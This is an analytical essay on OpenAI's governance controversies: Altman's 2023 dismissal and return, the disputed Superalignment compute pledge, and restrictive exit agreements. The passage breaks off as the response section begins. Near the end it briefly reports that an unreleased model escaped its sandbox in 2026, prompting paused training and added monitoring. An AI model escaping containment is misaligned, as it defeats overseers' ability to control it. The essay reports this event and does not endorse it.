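# How the OpenAI controversies of 2023 and 2024 became a case against voluntary AI safety governance

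## What is voluntary AI safety governance, and what happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023?

Voluntary AI safety governance, or self-regulation, is the set of safety rules, structures and promises that an AI company adopts without being legally required to. In 2023 and 2024, a series of controversies at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, led critics to argue that the public cannot rely on such governance. The question is whether the events support that conclusion or whether critics are counting one company's failure several times.

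The first controversy was a fight over who ran the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days agreed to take him back. Commentators immediately treated the episode as a test of self-regulation. That term covers at least four arrangements, and different people can enforce each one.

### Four arrangements under one name

One is a company's own legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power, and OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the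 investment for first-round investors, and the nonprofit would receive everything above it. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns. The duty to put the mission ahead of profit was therefore contractual, as the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain pointed out, quoting the company's operating agreement.

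The directors had to enforce this structure themselves, and their strongest means was the power to dismiss the chief executive. State attorneys general were a further check, because OpenAI had chosen to be a charity and charities answer to public officials. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, since 28 October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to advance a stated mission, and the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before allowing the change, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring. One concession lets a committee of the nonprofit's board halt the release of a model on safety grounds. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance.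 The coalition found this encouraging but complained that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted.

Companies also make promises to the public. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Its Preparedness Framework, a published plan for deciding when a model is safe to release, is another such promise. Outsiders are not parties to these promises, so they usually cannot sue if the company breaks them. Journalists can embarrass a company that goes back on its word, and employees who took a job because of the promise can leave. Legislators can also penalize companies for breaking published commitments, as California has done with SB 53. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI faces penalties under this law if it departs from one of its own safety frameworks.

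Commitments to governments look more official. Seven companies, OpenAI among them, accepted the first important set in July 2023. The text, The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight undertakings:

- to test models by "red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company try to draw out dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves;
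- to share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, against theft and insiders;
- to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
- to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarks;
- to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety evaluations;
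- to give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These commitments were narrower than the list suggests. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to systems more powerful than any released by the summer of 2023, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They were also vague. On societal risks, the companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what would count as doing so. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to turn the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own before they could grade the companies, sixteen of which had signed by then. OpenAI scored highest.

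Nobody could enforce the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues observed that they carried no penalties and that no one had set up a mechanism to monitor them or tell the public what the companies had done. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so critics who show that they were too weak to stand alone agree with the officials who negotiated them.

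In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would deem intolerable and how it would keep its models below that threshold. According to the UK government's press release, a company that could not do so would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The law firm Freshfields reported that the companies also agreed to give these duties sufficient resources and to be open about how they carried them out. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations joined by February 2025. The Seoul promise goes further than the White House text because it covers the decision whether to build a system. But each company sets its own threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the commitments include no penalty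 for exceeding it.

The last arrangement is the freedom of staff to object. Engineers see things that directors and officials do not, and they can complain internally, speak to the press, resign, or threaten to resign together. In March 2024 OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. This check depends on the staff and on how freely their employer lets them talk, which became a separate controversy at OpenAI. Nothing obliges employees to use their influence in favor of caution, and in November 2023 nearly all of them used it to bring Altman back.

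### The dismissal and the return

Before the crisis, OpenAI's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and a co-founder; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outside directors, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in their duties, but they gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company in solidarity.

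Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI upward of $13 billion, much of it as credit on Microsoft's own computers, now announced that it would hire Altman to head an AI research division of its own. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023), published on the legal site Lawfare on 28 November, describes the sequence of events. Over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return and the board's resignation. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

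Toner also came under pressure privately. She told the Wall Street Journal that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned her the company might collapse, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director unless she resigned at once. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner called this an intimidation tactic and held that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission. A director of an ordinary company could hardly say this, but it was at least arguable at OpenAI, whose structure made the business a means to the mission.

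The board gave way on 21 November and agreed to rehire Altman. Only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, as Toner and McCauley resigned and Sutskever lost his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when OpenAI also named three new directors.

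Lostri and her co-authors concluded that meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms is a "chimera". They reasoned that a company that wants both safety and sales must keep choosing between them, and that commercial interests eventually win, both inside the firm and in the market. The OpenAI crisis is a striking example. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but the employees and the main investor could effectively move the company elsewhere over a weekend, and no clause in the operating agreement could stop them.

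A less sweeping explanation is that the directors did the job badly. The law firm that later reviewed the affair found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. A board that had prepared its case and explained its decision to the staff might have withstood the pressure to reinstate him. A single case can't show whether the governance structure was weak or the directors used a strong one badly.

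The number of signatures on the employees' letter is also hard to interpret. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and signed it, explained her reasons under oath in 2026. According to an account of her testimony carried by SarkariForms, she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to take safety seriously. If many colleagues reasoned as she did, the letter is better evidence of Microsoft's leverage than of confidence in Altman, since an offer of jobs was enough to turn safety-minded employees against the board whose purpose was to protect the mission. On balance, that supports the structural reading.

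### The argument over motives

Lostri and colleagues, like many other commentators, assumed that the board had acted because Altman was moving too fast. They cited reports that researchers had warned about an algorithmic advance known as Q*, but acknowledged that the immediate cause remained unclear. Toner wrote after stepping down that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

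She gave details only in May 2024, in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. The directors took so long to act, she said, because Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each complaint.

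The new board commissioned a review from the American law firm WilmerHale, which began work on 8 December 2023, interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published its own summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith.

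Taylor and Summers relied on these findings when they replied to a May 2024 article in The Economist, in which Toner and McCauley argued that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance had failed. According to Kachwala's summary for Reuters, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, they rejected the idea that safety concerns had made it necessary to replace Altman and said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They also played down the ChatGPT launch, saying OpenAI had released it as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They agreed with their predecessors that AI needs effective regulation.

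Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers had not addressed the old board's complaint. The board had claimed a lack of candour, he wrote, and had never claimed an immediate safety problem. He also wrote that the earlier model was a tool for programmers and a different product from the ChatGPT that went viral.

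Marcus is right on the narrow point, and the review supports him. WilmerHale concluded that the statement of 17 November accurately set out the board's decision and its reasons, and the reason it gave was Altman's lack of candour. The review ruled out, as reasons for the decision, concerns about what OpenAI told investors, customers and partners, but not concerns about what Altman told the directors. Altman's openness with the new board also shows little about his conduct towards the old one, because it followed a crisis in which concealment had nearly cost him his job. However, the finding that his conduct did not mandate removal weakens any claim that the directors had no choice. OpenAI's summary does not state whether Altman had misled them, which is the central question.

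The two sides also used the word "safety" differently. Toner and the review agree that no particular dangerous product prompted the dismissal. But a board responsible for a company's safety mission depends on what its chief executive tells it. If Toner's account of the inaccurate information is correct, the directors could not know how well OpenAI's safety processes were working, whether or not any product was dangerous that autumn. Critics of self-regulation therefore cannot claim simply that cautious directors tried and failed to stop a reckless executive. They can still argue that the people with formal control of the company could not get reliable information from its chief executive and could not replace him when they tried.

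### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, after speaking to more than a hundred people close to him. They reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report of its review and had given its findings orally to the directors who commissioned it. In passages the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed, but a person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie". In the same passages, some board members told the reporters that doubts about the review's integrity might require another investigation.

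The review is weaker evidence because the report was not published. Outsiders cannot see which accusations the lawyers examined or how they weighed them. The public has only a few paragraphs from OpenAI, whose chief executive was the subject of the inquiry. Those paragraphs may be accurate, and they contain findings awkward for both sides, but nobody outside the company can check them.

The investigation also described the material that had persuaded the board, some seventy pages of internal messages and other evidence about Altman and Brockman that Sutskever had assembled. Marantz explained in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that it contained no single smoking gun, only many small incidents. One incident in the article directly concerns safety. Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India without finishing a mandatory safety check, and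 Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefing the board. McCauley learned of it from an employee who took her aside after a meeting.

Farrow did not think all this vindicated the old directors, who in his view had handled the affair poorly and disclosed too little. He was also sceptical of some of Altman's accusers. He and Marantz found no evidence for the lurid rumours that rivals had been spreading about Altman's private life, and Farrow thought they had obscured the better-founded criticism.

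### The Musk trial

More details emerged under oath after Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused them of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. Toner testified by video that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, according to Newsday (2026).

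McCauley's recorded testimony was similar to Toner's. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described repeated crises and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk's lawyer said to Altman that four people who had worked with him at the top of OpenAI (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) had all sworn that Altman had lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said and did not agree.

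Sworn testimony under cross-examination is better evidence than a podcast, and two of the four witnesses were senior executives who had observed Altman's conduct themselves. But the four accounts are not independent. Toner testified that the board's move against Altman started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and the directors then compared notes. All four witnesses had also fallen out with Altman or left the company by the time they testified.

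David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness for Musk at $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that none was required. Schizer said that the board of a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission could not accept this even if the model proved harmless. His opinion depends on those assumptions, which the jury never ruled on.

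On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. His claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which have time limits of two and three years (The Ringer, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims as untimely. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

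The Decoder (2026) reported that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about time limits. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust or enriched themselves at its expense. They also did not reach two points that Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* records: the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach, and OpenAI's defence that Musk's own attempts to poach its staff for a rival business barred him from relief. Musk announced that he would appeal. The jury was never asked whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and even a ruling on the substance would have concerned what became of a charity's assets and purpose.

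## Did OpenAI break its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team?

On 5 July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team and promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem the team was working on. Most voluntary safety promises are too vague to test, but this one contained a number. Critics say OpenAI broke the promise within a year, while the company says it is keeping it. They disagree about both how much computing power the team received and what OpenAI had promised.

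### What the team was for

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2023 companies did this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI expected the method to fail for superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than people, and it thought such systems could arrive within the decade. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the new team and gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

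The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that it could be trusted, and then run it on a vast scale to do the rest of the research. Other AI systems would help people judge its work. The team would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them.

This plan needed computing power more than staff. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2023), Leike said that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He said the strategy was to "turn compute into alignment", where "compute" means computing power.

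### The wording of the pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike told Filan that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered, so the 20% did not apply to chips the company ordered later.

Many people missed that the pledge was for a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 stock of computing power. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours a few weeks after the announcement, said in his introduction that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. One listener had noticed the difference, and Wiblin asked Leike about the concern that a fifth of the 2023 stock might become small as the company grew. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with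 earlier spending on alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase. He had told Filan that 20% was large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could commit that much and still train leading models.

OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, without expressly reserving it for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", because another group that was good at running methods at scale might end up using a lot of it. The problem was a narrow one, though, and OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation.

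### The end of the team

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike left the same week. Fortune (2024) had reported his resignation by 15 May, and on 17 May he explained why he had left in a series of posts on X.

Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety culture and processes "have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

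Leike had led the work and made this statement under his own name, so it is good evidence that there was a shortage. It is much weaker evidence of the shortage's size, because Leike wrote "sometimes", gave no quantities and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge.

OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It told the press that it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said that this change had begun "weeks ago", which would mean it started before the two leaders resigned. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a member of the team on leave from a university post, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the team "is being split up and merged into other teams" and that Leike's departure came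 as a shock. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, citing Wired, reported that the co-founder John Schulman would now direct work on the risks of more powerful models.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X. They wrote that they were grateful for his work and that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They did not address the complaint about compute. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, took the reply to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was building than on theoretical work on making future ones safe. If he was right, this bears directly on the pledge, because the compute was meant for work on future models.

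### What insiders told Fortune

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the company had never delivered the promised computing power. The article is based on accounts from half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

According to the sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the Superalignment team received its share through this ordinary process, with nothing set aside for the pledge. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. OpenAI routinely turned down the team's requests, the sources said, though the team's total budget never came close to the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati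 took part in the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions.

One source added that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it would get the full share every year, a quarter of it every year, or small amounts followed by a large allocation at the end. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

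Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis. According to people familiar with the team's work, Sutskever had no part in directing it after that November, which left it without the one member who had enough standing in the company to win arguments over its allocation. A sixth source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly right, since the allocation could have started low and then become harder to defend. But if the sixth source is right, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise while Sutskever was there to argue for it.

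All of this is testimony, as Kahn cites no budget documents, and a person "familiar with" a team may not have seen its accounts. Some of the sources had probably lost an internal contest for resources, and people in that position tend to remember the refusals. Still, they talked despite fearing for their jobs, their vested equity, or both, which is why they asked for anonymity. The details they gave also fit together, and they named the executives responsible, who could have denied the story.

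Another news report from the same days, reproduced by OODA Loop, supports part of Kahn's account. In it, a person from the team says that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute but often denied requests for a fraction of that. This person may well be one of Kahn's six sources.

### The New Yorker's figure

None of these reports gave a figure for how much compute the team received. In passages Zvi quotes from Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Altman, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

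According to the same passages, Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This exchange may matter more than the percentage. Leike told the reporters that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

Fortune's six sources and The New Yorker's four probably include fewer than ten different people. The team had about 25 members at the end, and a few managers and close collaborators also knew its budget. If 30 people were in a position to know, and each publication found its sources among them at random, the chance that at least one person spoke to both would be about 61%. If only 15 of the 30 were willing to talk to a reporter, it would be about 91%. The New Yorker's figure should therefore count as a more precise version of Fortune's story, told two years later and perhaps by some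 of the same people, rather than as independent confirmation.

### Three ways to count to 20%

Whether 1% to 2% breaks the promise depends on which of the three schedules OpenAI had in mind. Suppose OpenAI had secured a total of 100 units of compute by July 2023. It could then have owed 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth.

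The New Yorker's percentage is a share of OpenAI's total compute, which kept growing, while the pledge is a share of the fixed amount the company had in July 2023. If that amount was 100 units and the total had since doubled to 200, 1% to 2% of the total would be 2 to 4 units a year.

| Schedule | Units owed in each of years one to three | Units owed in year four | Total | Are 2 to 4 units enough in year one? |
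|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full share every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | No |
| Even spread | 5 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Back-loaded | 1 or 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 | Yes |

OpenAI missed the full-share schedule by a wide margin on any plausible growth rate. It may have come closer to meeting the even spread than the table suggests. If its total compute had grown to 250 units, a 2% share would have been 5 units, enough to meet the even spread. At a 1% share, the total would have had to reach 500. OpenAI has not said how fast its compute grew in those months, so it probably missed the even spread, but this is not certain. The age of the chips makes a miss more likely, because the stock of July 2023 included chips on order, and a fair fifth of it would have contained some of the newest hardware.

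Fortune's reporting cannot settle this either. Its sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute, but that would also be true of a team that received 5 units a year, exactly what the even spread required.

The back-loaded schedule fits the research plan better than the other two do, though it sounds like an excuse. Leike told Wiblin that nothing the field had at the time was really ready to run at scale. Heavy use of compute would come once an automated researcher existed and OpenAI wanted to run it as much as possible. He also told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use the compute wisely, and that it might need much less than 20% or a lot more. A sensible manager with that plan would not have handed over 20 units in the first year.

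Back-loading also lets OpenAI keep the promise with a small share of its compute. Stein-Perlman, writing on the forum LessWrong in May 2024, pointed out that a fifth of the July 2023 compute might be quite little by 2027, and wondered why people considered it a big commitment. To continue the example, suppose OpenAI's total kept doubling, from 200 units in the first year to 400, 800 and 1,600 in the next three. A constant 1% would yield 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, a total of 30. OpenAI could therefore give superintelligence alignment only 1% of its compute each year and still deliver more than the 20 units it had promised.

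### What the dissolution changes

A back-loaded promise of compute requires the team to still exist when most of the compute comes due. OpenAI disbanded the team in its first year, with more than three years of the pledge left, including the year when most of the 20 units would have come due, so the team could never receive them.

Dissolving the team did not strictly break the promise, because OpenAI had pledged the compute for work on the alignment problem, not to the team itself. Schulman's researchers, or whoever succeeded them, could have received it instead. But the dissolution removed the main reason to expect a large allocation later. The case for waiting was that a dedicated group would spend the early years learning how to use the chips well. Scattering that group made it less likely that anyone would have a plan ready for the fourth year.

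The rest of the evidence also counts against a deliberate schedule. If OpenAI had intended to deliver most of the compute in 2026 and 2027, it could have told the team so when it asked, and the refusals would have caused much less bitterness. Kahn's source said the team never got such an explanation. Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment was unrealistic, which would be an odd objection if the compute were simply not due yet. OpenAI probably never worked out how it would deliver the promised compute, and although the wording permits a back-loaded schedule, probably no one at the company intended one.

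### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman about safety and employment practices at OpenAI (US Senate, 2024). They began by asking whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked it to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it had no such plans, to state the percentage that safety research was getting.

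The senators had misquoted the pledge. They left out "secured to date", which made the pledge sound like a share of all OpenAI's compute, and they wrote "AI safety" where OpenAI had written about superintelligence alignment. Their footnote cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article.

NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month. Kwon corrected the senators' first slip but repeated the second. Kwon described the pledge as a promise to spend at least a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 on AI safety over several years. Kwon wrote that the company had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the business, rather than one team, and was still keeping it. The letter gave no percentage and described no steps towards the 20%.

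Altman repeated the point in a post on X, reproduced by NDTV. He wrote that OpenAI would devote at least a fifth of "the computing resources" to safety work across the company, and presented this as what OpenAI had announced the previous July. He did not mention that the fifth was of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so a reader would naturally take it to mean a fifth of all its compute.

OpenAI is right that the pledged compute was never reserved for one team. The pledge's original text supports this, and so does Leike's explanation to Wiblin a year earlier, before the dispute began. Critics who describe the pledge as a promise of 20% to the Superalignment team go beyond its wording, as did The New Yorker when it wrote that OpenAI had pledged that the team would get the compute.

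But OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that the compute would go to solving superintelligence alignment, which does not support the claim that the pledge was always about safety across the company. The difference is large in practice. Leike told Filan that the work of aligning OpenAI's current models had moved to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. Much of that work also made ChatGPT a better product. If it counts as safety, OpenAI could satisfy the 2024 version of the pledge without running any experiments on superintelligence.

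Murati's reported reply to Leike, that the pledge had never been realistic, is also awkward for OpenAI here. If the executives had always understood the pledge to cover the whole company, she would more naturally have told him that other teams were using the compute. The reply comes from a journalistic account of a private conversation, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the other evidence about how people inside the company understood the promise at the time.

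More recent events show how much the word "safety" can cover. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the 20% pledged in July 2023 is a coincidence, because the pledge was a share of the company's stock of computing power at that time. Monitoring today's models is also a different activity from research into controlling much smarter ones, though it uses real resources and is quite possibly more useful than the 2023 plan. It would presumably count towards the pledge under the wording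 that OpenAI gave the senators, but most of it would not under the original wording.

It is also unclear how much work on superintelligence alignment continued. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker investigation, reports that when the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A company still directing a fifth of its 2023 compute to superintelligence alignment should have been able to offer an interview with someone who worked on it. However, one remark by a press officer is weak evidence, and the researchers may have used another name for their work.

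### Did OpenAI break the promise?

OpenAI pledged the computing power for superintelligence alignment, but a year later it described the pledge as one for safety in general. This change is the best-supported charge against the company because anyone can check it by reading OpenAI's two statements, without relying on anonymous sources.

The Superalignment team very probably received far less computing power than it had reason to expect. Leike said publicly that compute was short, and every source Kahn spoke to agreed. OpenAI has disputed where the better chips went and who the promise was for, but it did not offer a higher figure for the team in any of these exchanges. The estimate of 1% to 2% is less certain, since it rests on four people's recollections and could refer to several different quantities. Still, the true figure would have to be at least five times as high to resemble what most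 people in 2023 took the announcement to mean.

Outsiders cannot determine whether OpenAI has broken the literal promise. They would need to know how much compute the company had secured in July 2023, how much it has since spent on superintelligence alignment across all its teams, and what it counts as alignment spending. OpenAI gave the senators none of these figures. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still, in theory, deliver the full amount.

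OpenAI probably did break its promise as the pledge would ordinarily be understood. The people who relied on it were mostly researchers deciding whether to join OpenAI or stay there, and in 2023 they had only the ordinary meaning of the words to go on. No breach can be proved, because OpenAI published a percentage without a schedule, a definition of what counted or an obligation to report.

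## Why did safety staff leave OpenAI, and what did their exit agreements forbid?

Kahn's sources on the compute shortage asked for anonymity partly because they feared losing OpenAI shares they had already earned. Their fear was justified, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened their vested equity if they refused. These exit agreements came to light in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. Several other safety researchers had already left by then, and more soon followed. Any account of why they left has to allow for the agreements, because anyone who had signed could not publicly give reasons that criticised the company.

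### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, which they earn, or "vest", on a schedule. People in the technology industry regard vested equity as the employee's property, like wages already paid. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion at the time, and a departing employee's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that the exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Because of the secrecy clause, people who had signed could not warn colleagues who had yet to resign, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was content or bound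 by the agreement.

Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. From these she pieced together how OpenAI obtained the signatures:

1. In a separation letter, OpenAI told leavers to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Such a release is usually a promise not to sue over past events.
2. OpenAI then sent them a release that also contained the lifetime ban on criticism. All it offered in return was the equity they had already earned.
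3. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI answered that it required a signature within seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".
4. One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that, without a signature, he could not take part in future sales of it.

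Losing the right to sell was nearly as serious as losing the shares. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its staff have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell to chosen buyers. If OpenAI excludes someone from every tender offer, that person still owns the shares but cannot turn them into money. OpenAI could therefore say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity while still threatening to block a former employee from getting millions of dollars for their shares.

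OpenAI's power to do this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles its equity. Under these documents, departing employees lost all their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed, and it had complete discretion over who could join a tender offer. Altman signed the documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page are his. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the threat to vested equity had been in place since 2019. OpenAI was still using these terms on 29 April 2024, the date on one set of exit papers.

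Most departing employees signed the exit agreements, but Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The Decoder reported that he expected to lose money equal to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He seems to have been the first person to refuse and then talk about it, which helped to bring the agreements to light. He kept his equity when OpenAI backed down, but he still cannot say everything he knows because he signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined.

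### OpenAI's response

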